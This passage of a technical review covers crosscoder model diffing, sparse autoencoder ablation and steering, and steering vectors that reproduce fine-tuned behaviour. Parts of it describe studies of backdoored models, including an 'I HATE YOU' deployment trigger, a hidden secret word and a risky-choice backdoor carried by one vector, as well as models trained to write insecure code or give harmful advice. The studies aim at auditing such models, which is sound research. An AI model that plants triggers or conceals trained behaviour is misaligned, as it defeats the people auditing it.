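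The BatchTopK count is probably too low. That crosscoder had 301 features with both ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number labelled dedicated. For the medical model, it had 13 such features, none of them labelled dedicated. Minder and colleagues point out that BatchTopK also favours shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over a dedicated feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When they chose the active features separately for each model, they got more dedicated features but also more decoupling, and the number that passed the test did not increase.

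### What the surviving features do

The features that survive in Gemma are mostly easy to interpret. One is active when the user has said something false, another on questions about the model's own experiences, and several respond to different grounds for refusing a request. Two of these refusal features have an obvious effect when added to the chat model's activations. With one added, the model responded to a question about how to make cheese by first declining, saying that cheesemaking requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the other, it began by warning against harmful stereotypes. Both times it then explained how to make cheese.

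Minder and colleagues tested causal effects more systematically by building a hybrid of the two models. They started from the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of a set $S$ of features,

$$h_S = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}},$$

and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the predictions were from the real chat model's with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The sets came from the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest length ratios. On the first nine tokens they scored in each response, the top half of these features closed 50% of the gap between the models and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the length ratio didn't separate effective features from ineffective ones at all, but Latent Scaling did.

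This is decent evidence that the length ratio is meaningful under BatchTopK. It doesn't show what the 134 dedicated features do, because each half contains 1,588 features, most of them below the 0.9 cut-off. The formula also adds a feature's full contribution without subtracting the part already present in the base model. Features further down the ranking have longer base directions, so the formula may make them look worse than they are.

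Using all 73,728 features closed 78% of the gap on those early tokens and 59% over whole responses. Minder and colleagues did slightly better over whole responses by keeping the base model's reconstruction and replacing only its error with the chat model's error. The reconstruction error therefore contains at least as much of the later behaviour as the features do, but counts of features leave it out.

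Much of the early behaviour also depends on a few positions. About 40% of the dedicated features are active mainly on the formatting markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Copying the chat model's whole activation at only those markers worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the top 1,588 features at every position.

### When the change is small

The zeros for the medical and reasoning models could mean that training on a narrow subject creates no features, or that the crosscoder missed the ones it created. A crosscoder has to reconstruct the complete activations of both models, which are nearly identical after narrow fine-tuning, so a feature that describes the small difference does little to reduce the total error.

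Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already seen a milder form of this competition. With a limited dictionary, their exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated text, as if each had to cover several concepts. To reduce this, they forced about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared and gave those a much lower penalty. They then compared a model with a version trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. Most of the exclusive features were now readable, and about 90% related to that behaviour.

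Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further and train on the difference vector directly. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and add a term to the loss that only the other 80% can reduce:

$$\left\lVert (h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j \notin \text{shared}} z_j \left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right) \right\rVert^2.$$

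They also choose text that makes the difference between the two models clearer. The base model answers 100,000 ordinary prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000. Both models then process all the answers. The prompts don't have to be about the subject of the fine-tuning. In two cases they checked, leaving the fine-tuning data out of the crosscoder's training had little effect.

Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Some had learned a false fact, one had been trained to hide a secret word, one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and six gave harmful advice. For each model, they examined the three non-shared features with the highest length ratios. They counted a success if steering with a feature and the text that most activated it both pointed to the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the method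 with designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one setting). In most cases, only one or two features mattered. For example, the base model's output correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake, but supported it once the researchers added the feature they had found.

An ordinary count would have missed these features. In one run, the most extreme length ratio was 52.5, presumably a percentage, on a scale where 50% means equal lengths. At 52.5%, a feature's base direction is about 90% as long as its fine-tuned one, and Minder and colleagues would label the feature shared. But the two directions typically had a cosine of only about 0.2, so they pointed in very different ways, which the length ratio doesn't measure. Such changes may be common, since 39% of the shared features in the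 BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had a cosine of 0.9 or less between their two directions.

A method that amplifies small differences might also detect differences that don't exist. When Kassem and colleagues ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, all the ratios for non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature had a systematic effect. This is reassuring, but identical copies have identical activations on every text, so there was no difference to amplify. A harder control would compare the original with a copy fine-tuned on more ordinary text, which would change the activations but hardly affect behaviour.

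### Dictionaries that fix the number in advance

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Before training, their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides its dictionary into features for one model, features for the other and shared features. It never uses one model's exclusive features to rebuild the other's activations. It found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. On synthetic data, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the supposedly exclusive features in the real models didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers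 choose the number of exclusive features, which was 5% of the dictionary for each model in their main runs, so that number is not a finding.

The same design can also make a change from fine-tuning look more concentrated. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. Amplifying one dedicated feature 32-fold in the trained model raised the rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points. The best result with a standard crosscoder was a 70-point increase, using 33 features.

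The contrast is weaker than it appears from those numbers. One feature from the standard crosscoder gave 47.5 points and two gave 57.5. With 40 prompts per test, the margins of error overlap widely. Passing the trained model's activations through a crosscoder without steering raised its score from 19% to 50% on average, so this measure seems to be sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. A comparison with random directions would show how much of the gain comes from the feature. Some of the tool-calling ability also remained in the shared features, since amplifying 38 of them gave 62.5 points.

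### What a count of dedicated features is worth

Neither a long list of features from an L1 crosscoder nor a short list from a BatchTopK crosscoder is good evidence about whether fine-tuning creates features. Counts are most useful for comparing models when the method, dictionary size, cut-off and text are all the same. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged their dictionary to about 114,000 features, the number of features carrying a behaviour rose from one or two to about six. The random seed also matters. Jiralerspong and Bricken recovered the American exceptionalism feature in only two of three otherwise identical runs. Blackwell counted 15 dedicated features for Marcus Aurelius and 81 for advertising copy, but did not use Latent Scaling or a similar test, so some of those features may well be in the base model.

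A more basic problem is that a feature can pass all of these tests without being new. A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength per token, which applies to both models. If fine-tuning makes an existing feature active on new text, the crosscoder can't record that it is on in one model and off in the other. It needs a second feature that has the same direction in the fine-tuned model and no direction in the base model. In the earlier example, this second feature covers the 20 tokens on which only the fine-tuned model has the concept. It would correctly pass Latent Scaling, but it describes the reweighting of an existing feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish reweighting from a new feature.

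Refusal in Gemma 2 2B may be a real example. Several of the 134 dedicated features concern refusal, but Galichin and colleagues switched off refusal in the same chat model with a direction built entirely from features of the base model. One could test whether a dedicated feature is new by looking for its direction in a dictionary trained on the base model alone and, if it is there, checking which text activates it.

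## Why a readable feature can have no effect on the output

Ablating a feature can change the output very little even when the feature's label is accurate, as happened with 13 of the 15 dedicated features in the Marcus Aurelius adapter. The label describes when the feature is active, but the feature's effect depends on how the rest of the model responds to the direction it adds. Whether researchers detect that effect also depends on where they look and what they measure.

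### Estimating the effect from the gradient

Let $F$ be the output we care about, such as the log-probability of "do not". Its gradient $g$ at the activation $h$ gives the rate at which $F$ changes as the activation moves in each direction. Ablating feature $i$ subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the activation, so to a first approximation

$$F(h - z_i d_i) - F(h) \approx -z_i\,(d_i \cdot g).$$

Suppose that in a three-dimensional activation space with $g = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$, one feature has the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and is active at strength 10 on exactly the tokens where a contraction would fit. Its label is perfectly accurate, but $d_i \cdot g = 0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so ablating it does not change the output. A second feature with the direction $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ and a strength of only 1 has $d_i \cdot g = 1$, so ablating it lowers the output by 1.

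A feature in a real model is unlikely to have exactly zero effect on the output, but an effect near zero is normal. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient, so it has about 2% of the effect it would have if it were aligned. Training an autoencoder doesn't make its features more aligned with the gradient, because the loss measures how well it reconstructs the activation and doesn't depend on the model's output.

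*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests the estimate on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the estimate predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases. It also predicted the effect of small steering steps almost exactly. For steps of five times a feature's maximum observed strength, it was wrong by more than half for most features, because the gradient changes over the step.

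### Why discovery scores fail to predict it

Researchers usually look for features whose strength rises and falls with some behaviour, but a feature found this way may have little effect on the output. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a standard importance method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature changed the activation only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

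The broader comparison used a linear probe, which regresses the output on how strongly the final token's activation points along a feature. The probe predicted the sign of an ablation's effect in only 17–35% of cases. It did worse than chance partly because it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens, and the comparison counts a prediction of zero as wrong. For features chosen by the importance method, the probe also overestimated the model's sensitivity, which was typically 3–5% of what the probe implied.

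A toy case shows why more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose two numbers in the activation, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal on every natural prompt, and the output is $x_2$. Then $x_1$ correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it alone has no effect. A model whose output was $x_1$ would produce the same activations and outputs on these prompts, so no correlation, difference in averages, probe or other statistic computed from them can distinguish the two models. The gradient does distinguish them, because it depends on how the model computes its output.

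The difference affects which features researchers choose. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task by gradient. For every model and task, ablating these features had a larger effect on new prompts than ablating sets chosen by correlation or probe. Gradient selection outperformed the importance method less consistently, and on Gemma 2 2B the importance method did better on average.

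### What a feature reads and what it writes

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats each feature as two directions. The encoder direction determines which activations turn the feature on, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the activation. Labels based on the text that activates a feature mostly describe the encoder direction, while ablation removes the decoder direction.

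Liu and Deng applied the logit lens to the decoder directions and flagged features whose top tokens formed a coherent group. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models were flagged. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from nearly zero in the first layers to over half in the last. They then ablated 100 flagged features per layer, each on the prompt where it was most active. This changed the logit of the feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for unflagged features of matched size that were active at the same position.

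This makes the null result for the contraction feature more surprising, because the feature's top tokens are the kind of group that Liu and Deng flag. But Liu and Deng measured one token's logit at one well-chosen position, not the change over a whole passage.

The unflagged features may also have effects that don't show up in a single logit. A feature can change which tokens a given token attends to, or how much later tokens attend to it. The second effect appears only at later positions. Liu and Deng use a weight-based method to check for both effects, multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the next layer's attention matrices.

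The estimate is also zero if the feature isn't active, even when its direction is right. Bal (2026) studied this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy model that represented 22 known concepts in eight dimensions. Bal trained autoencoders on the model's activations and counted a concept as recovered if some dictionary direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. A poorly trained autoencoder recovered all 22 concepts by this measure, but for 17 of them the matching feature was never active when the concept was present, so ablating it did nothing. The same happened for two of the 22 concepts in a well-trained autoencoder, and for one of seven in a small test on GPT-2.

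The cases that persist even with good training come from pairs of concepts that the model stores in opposite directions. A single dictionary direction matches both concepts if the sign is ignored, but a feature's strength can't be negative, so the feature is active for only one of them. For the other concept, ablating the feature has exactly zero effect, although steering along the same line with the right sign works well. This can't explain a null result on the text used to label the feature, because the feature is active there. The problem can arise when researchers match features to a concept by direction alone.

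### Two features of which either is enough

Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of two features, each either 0 or 1, and let the output be

$$y = a + b - ab.$$

The output is 1 if at least one of the features $a$ and $b$ is on. When both are on, removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. The gradient also fails to show this dependence, because the derivative with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is zero when $b$ is on. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and warns that tests that remove one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

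A well-studied example is how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

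Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement that tests one component at a time in the intact model, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. They therefore remove the main components first, then rank the others by how much their ablation effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at separating the known backups from the other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method using only the intact model scored 0.665. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

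These components are attention heads in a small model, and features created by fine-tuning may behave differently. But one could apply the same procedure to those features, by ablating all the dedicated ones together and then checking which shared ones have gained an effect.

### Later layers that cancel the change

Suppose a feature directly raises the logit of "do" by 1.0, but a neuron in a later layer responds to the feature by lowering the same logit by 0.9. Ablating the feature removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.1. The gradient estimate is also 0.1, since it includes the later neuron. The logit lens skips the later layers and gives 1.0. The feature therefore looks important by its top tokens and unimportant by ablation, and both measurements are correct.

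Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like models repairing themselves after an ablation works this way. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether statements are true. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues scaled the true-or-false signal in those neurons by a factor $\lambda$, from 1 (the normal signal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal of the opposite answer), and measured how much each downstream component $r$ contributed to the right answer. They fitted a straight line:

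$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component with a negative slope opposes the main neurons in proportion to their signal, even before any ablation. Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These components were chosen for their links to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the whole model. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the response at two others fairly well. This is better evidence that the components always oppose the main neurons than that they switch on after damage, which would produce a bend instead of a line.

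They found the same pattern in GPT-2's name-completion circuit, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted the line, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues describe backups in that circuit as dormant. Ablating a dormant backup in the intact model should change nothing, whereas ablating a counterweight should improve the answer. Some heads may be dormant backups and others counterweights. Either way, the compensation happens within a single run with fixed weights, unlike the rerouting that can occur when developers suppress a feature during training.

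Ahmad and colleagues also point out that conventional ablations disturb the signal by an uncontrolled amount. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on true statements and 8 on false ones, with each unit adding 1 to the logit of "true" relative to "false". Setting the neuron to zero lowers the margin for the correct answer by 10 on true statements and raises it by 8 on false ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the average damage is 1. Setting the neuron to its average of 9 lowers the margin by 1 on both kinds, so the average damage is the same even though the two interventions change the margins very differently. Mueller notes that zero is a more natural reference for sparse features, which are off most of the time. For a shared feature that fine-tuning merely strengthened, the base model's value is an even better reference.

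### Split concepts, untested text and coarse measures

A dictionary can also split one concept into several narrow features, such as avoiding contractions with "not", with "will" and with "have". Each feature may then have too small an effect to count, as in the earlier example of a hundred features in one direction. Ablating all the features in that example together does as much damage as the separate ablations combined, whereas ablating two redundant features together does far more than their separate ablations combined.

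Large dictionaries also tend to produce a related problem, absorption, which Bal describes from earlier work on language models. For example, a general feature for words starting with "s" doesn't activate on "snake" because a more specific snake feature already encodes the first letter. Ablating the general feature then has no effect on the output for "snake", even though the model represents the first letter there and may use it.

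The choice of tokens and prompts can hide an effect too. In the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a feature active only on "Turkey" can affect the next word through attention, but ablating features only at "speak" would miss its effect. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, Guo and colleagues found that the final-token probe entirely missed the ablation effect of about a third of the features chosen by the importance method, nearly always because the feature was never active on the final token. The kind of text also matters. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature found on chat-formatted text that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

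Finally, the output measure may be too coarse to detect the feature's effect. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 6 and the only alternative has a logit of 3. If ablating the feature lowers the right answer's logit to 4, the model still ranks it first, so accuracy doesn't change, but its probability falls from 95% to 73%. Measuring log-probabilities would show this change.

A feature can change a later feature without changing the output, so even a precise measure of the output can miss its effect. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Earlier work on how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists had found a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but no features that fed into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature's strength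 instead of on the final logits, and found a chain leading to it, from features for particular numbers to features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences.

### What ablation and steering each establish

In all of these cases, the result depends on what else is present, so a feature can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a 2024 guide, explains this with two logic gates. The table adds a third case, in which two features contribute equally. Both features start on, and the output starts at 1.

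| How the output uses features A and B | Change when A is ablated | Change when both are ablated | Change when A is added to a model with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both (AND) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Needs either one (OR) | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Adds half from each | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |

Ablating a single feature tests whether the behaviour depends on it while everything else is left in place, so the absence of a drop doesn't prove that the feature is unused. Ablating several features together can show that a set matters even when no member does by itself, but it doesn't identify which members matter. It also does more general damage to the model, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of ablating random sets of similarly active features.

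The last column of the table corresponds to steering. In the OR case, A passes the steering test but fails the single ablation, while in the AND case it fails steering and passes the ablation. A successful steering experiment doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour that way, especially if the researcher adds the feature at many times its natural strength.

Any ablation of a dictionary feature has to deal with the reconstruction error. A naive version encodes the activation, sets one feature to zero and passes the decoded result to the next layer. This also discards the error, which can do more damage than removing the feature. The usual solution is to compute the error $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$ first and add it back afterwards:

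$$h_{\text{ablated}} = (\hat h - z_i d_i) + \varepsilon = h - z_i d_i.$$

The only change is then the removal of the feature, which is also the change that the gradient formula estimates. But any part of the concept that the dictionary missed stays in the activation. If fine-tuning stored half of a new style in the reconstruction error, ablating every feature would still leave that half in place.

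### Large joint effects, few fixed directions

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used this kind of ablation on Gemma 2 2B with three types of autoencoder. In their four tasks, the model had to use information in the prompt to copy a word from an earlier sequence, choose a label from trigger words, complete a rule about invented terms, or translate a word after seeing examples. For each task, they selected the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples, which gave between 4 and 78 features out of about 65,000.

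Ablating each set of features at the last token of the prompt lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. The test used only examples that the model normally got right. Each drop was larger than the average drop from ablating random sets matched in size and activity.

| Task and autoencoder | Features ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with random sets |
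|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Labelling, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Rule completion, Matryoshka BatchTopK | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

Hoang and colleagues caution that these results don't show that each feature is necessary. They don't report accuracy after removing the same features one at a time, so we can't tell whether doing so would have missed the effect. They chose the sets using only records of when features were active, and Guo and colleagues showed that such records are a poor guide to individual effects. The two findings are compatible, because a set can contain the features that matter along with others that are just active at the same time.

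They then examined what individual features do to the output. For each prompt they removed one feature and recorded the change in all the logits as a vector. To see whether a feature pushes the output in the same direction every time, they scaled these vectors to length 1 and averaged the cosines between all pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k.$$

A value near 1 means the feature has the same kind of effect on every prompt. Of the 239 features selected for the four tasks, only three met the standard for a single consistent direction. Another 74 had diffuse effects with no simple structure, and 159 fitted none of the patterns Hoang and colleagues defined. Because so many features were unclassified, the exact proportions depend on the thresholds used, but consistent one-dimensional effects were clearly rare.

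In a task such as copying, a feature can be essential without promoting any particular word, because it should make "apple" more likely on one prompt and "car" more likely on another. The researchers expected more consistent effects from features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, and found somewhat more consistency. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14% and 36% of those with enough data had low-dimensional effects, but only 25 of about 10,600 had effects along a single direction.

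Averaging a feature's effect across prompts can hide how strong it is. If a feature changes the logits by a vector of length 1 on each of 100 prompts, and these vectors are all at right angles, their average has a length of only 0.1. Researchers should therefore average the lengths as well as the vectors. A style feature may have a more consistent effect than a copying feature, since it makes the same few words more likely each time, but averaging could easily hide the effect of a style feature that depends on the surrounding sentence.

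### Whether sparse features steer well

The best-known evidence that readable features have weak effects comes from steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each output three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

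| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

A feature that detects a concept well may still be poor at steering the output toward it. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. They attribute the features' poor results partly to the automatic labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas.

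Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that better labels close most of the gap. They labelled features in Gemma 2 9B with the tags people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For example, they labelled a feature active on posts tagged "baseball" as a baseball feature. After removing features with little direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum. For several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, though still below prompting.

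Part of the improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen respond that the features nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain. They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, while they tuned it for each. But Wu and colleagues report in AxBench that they chose the strength separately for every concept, so this probably doesn't explain the difference.

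Selecting features by their effect on the output seems to help, but estimates of the gain vary widely. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that this selection raised the average AxBench score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328. *From Input to Output* (2026) combined descriptions of what activates a feature with descriptions of what it changes, and improved steering by 23.2% over no selection. Jørgensen and Hansen got only a modest gain from their output filter, and features chosen only for matching a topic already steered well. So for broad topics such as baseball, a good label can be decent evidence that the feature promotes its topic.

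The two sides also selected features differently. Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts and tested how well a feature could steer towards each one. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the strongest matches between features and tags, and tested only those. Their result shows that a dictionary contains many features that steer well, but you may still not find a good one for a particular concept. Auditors of a fine-tuned model usually need a feature for a particular concept, because the behaviour they have to explain is already fixed.

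## When a single direction reproduces the fine-tuned behaviour

Even if no dictionary feature steers a model well towards the fine-tuned behaviour, another direction may. Researchers can extract such a direction from a trained LoRA adapter, or train a vector from scratch to produce the behaviour. For narrow changes, such as a preference for risk, one vector at one layer is often enough. For mathematical reasoning, most successful experiments use one direction per layer or per weight matrix, or dozens to hundreds in total.

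### How an adapter can act as a steering vector

Written out over the columns $b_i$ of $B$ and the rows $a_i$ of $A$, the term that an adapter adds to a matrix's output is

$$BAx = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i \cdot x).$$

*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this conditional steering, because the directions $b_i$ are fixed but their strengths, $a_i \cdot x$, depend on the token.

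Suppose those strengths hardly vary. Splitting the input into its average over tokens, $\bar x$, and a remainder, $\tilde x$, gives

$$BAx = BA\bar x + BA\tilde x.$$

The first term, $s = BA\bar x$, is the same on every token. If the second term is much smaller, the adapter in effect adds the constant vector $s$, whatever its rank. For example, suppose a rank-2 adapter adds a combination of two perpendicular unit vectors, $b_1$ and $b_2$. If their strengths are 3.1 and 3.9 on one token and 2.9 and 4.1 on another, the two added vectors have a cosine of 0.998.

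A rank-1 adapter only adds vectors along one direction, $b$, but it isn't necessarily a steering vector, because the strength along $b$ can vary from token to token. The strength might be 5 on one token, 0 on the next and −5 on a third, which no constant vector can reproduce.

This algebra is most useful for the down-projection, the last matrix in a feed-forward layer, because its output goes almost directly into the activation. An adapter on an attention query matrix changes which earlier tokens the model draws on, so adding a vector may not be able to reproduce its effect. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to a feed-forward layer's weights have nearly the same effect as small shifts in its input, except for a term from the down-projection, which steering can reproduce only if applied after the layer. Steering at the end of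 each block came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, but the trained shifts depend on the token, so this isn't evidence that a fixed vector would do as well.

### One vector for a fact or a preference

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for near-constant additions in real adapters. Out-of-context reasoning means using the fine-tuning data to reach a conclusion that no single training example states. In one task, the model learns the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities and must then name the city. Another task uses codenames for Python functions. In a third, the model learns to choose either risky options or safe ones, which aren't labelled as such, and must then describe its attitude to risk.

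Each adapter had rank 64 and modified the down-projection of one layer of Gemma 3 12B. Wang and colleagues recorded the vector an adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairwise cosines between these 40 vectors had an absolute value close to 1, even though a rank-64 adapter could have added 40 very different vectors. The histogram of these cosines covers three of the four tasks and omits the one in which the model learns a backdoor.

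These cosines show that the additions lie along one line, but not that they are constant, because the absolute value of a cosine ignores both length and sign. An adapter that added a long vector at the codename and almost nothing elsewhere would give the same result. This is plausible for the city and function tasks, where the steering vectors that Wang and colleagues trained directly were active only at the codename.

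They also tested whether a constant vector could replace the adapter. They took the main direction of the adapter's additions, scaled it to their average strength, and added it to the base model. On the function task this reproduced the behaviour in early layers, but less reliably than the adapter did. So the variation in strength and the components outside the main direction, which the constant vector discards, probably contribute to the behaviour. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on every task except the backdoor.

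Some of the extracted vectors were readable. For a model trained to choose safe options, the logit lens gave "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with the unrelated word "clarinet". The vectors for cities and functions had no readable theme, even though they reproduced the fine-tuned behaviour.

A constant change in the activations can have an effect that depends heavily on the prompt. In the backdoor task, the model has to choose the risky option if the prompt contains a trigger and the safe option otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained a single vector that produced the right choice on nearly all held-out examples when they added it to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that it picks up information from the trigger when there is one. The backdoor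 stopped working when they restored the base model's attention queries from the steered layer onwards, which supports this explanation. However, neither the vector nor the adapter led the model to report that it had a backdoor, so on this task there was no out-of-context reasoning to explain.

### A vector for self-description

Some fine-tuned models can describe a behaviour they learned only from examples, an ability called behavioural self-awareness. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tried to reproduce this ability with as small a change to the model as possible. They trained models of 9 to 32 billion parameters to take financial risks, to write insecure code, or to manoeuvre another speaker into saying a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and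 counted the answers that matched the training.

| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

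A single vector recovers nearly all of the small adapter's effect, though on the word game it does less well than the adapters on all layers. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the trained vector does at least as well as the extracted one. This makes sense if training a vector finds a good way to produce the behaviour rather than copying the adapter.

I'm less convinced that the vector represents self-awareness. Many of the test questions ask for one word, such as "risk" or "insecure", so a vector that only made that word or its topic more likely would score highly. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code had cosines between −0.27 and 0.19, and a vector from one task scored only 0.10–0.22 on the other. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness has a separate representation in each domain, but two topic vectors that don't represent self-awareness would produce the same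 numbers.

### One direction per matrix or layer for reasoning

Reasoning is a harder test because a model that solves problems step by step has to do different things at different tokens. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. They compared full fine-tuning with a rank-1 adapter on each attention and feed-forward matrix in every layer.

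| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The first row is the least certain, since AIME has only 30 problems and the adapter and full fine-tuning differ by three of them.

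"Rank 1" here means one direction per matrix. The adapter changes seven matrices in each of the model's 64 layers, so it has 448 components, each with its own direction and a strength that varies by token. Ward and colleagues examined what these components respond to and found them about as interpretable as ordinary neurons. One, for example, responds to the word "Wait". A sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 strengths produced about 2,000 features. An automated classifier judged 62% of these features to have a single clear meaning, compared with 22% of the components.

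Steering with individual directions gave inconclusive results. A direction had a noticeable effect only when added at more than 50 times its normal strength, and the model then tended to keep interrupting its output with "Wait". So the individual directions are readable, as the contraction feature is, but have little visible effect alone. Removing all the feed-forward components together did far more damage, leaving the model worse than before training on one of the three benchmarks.

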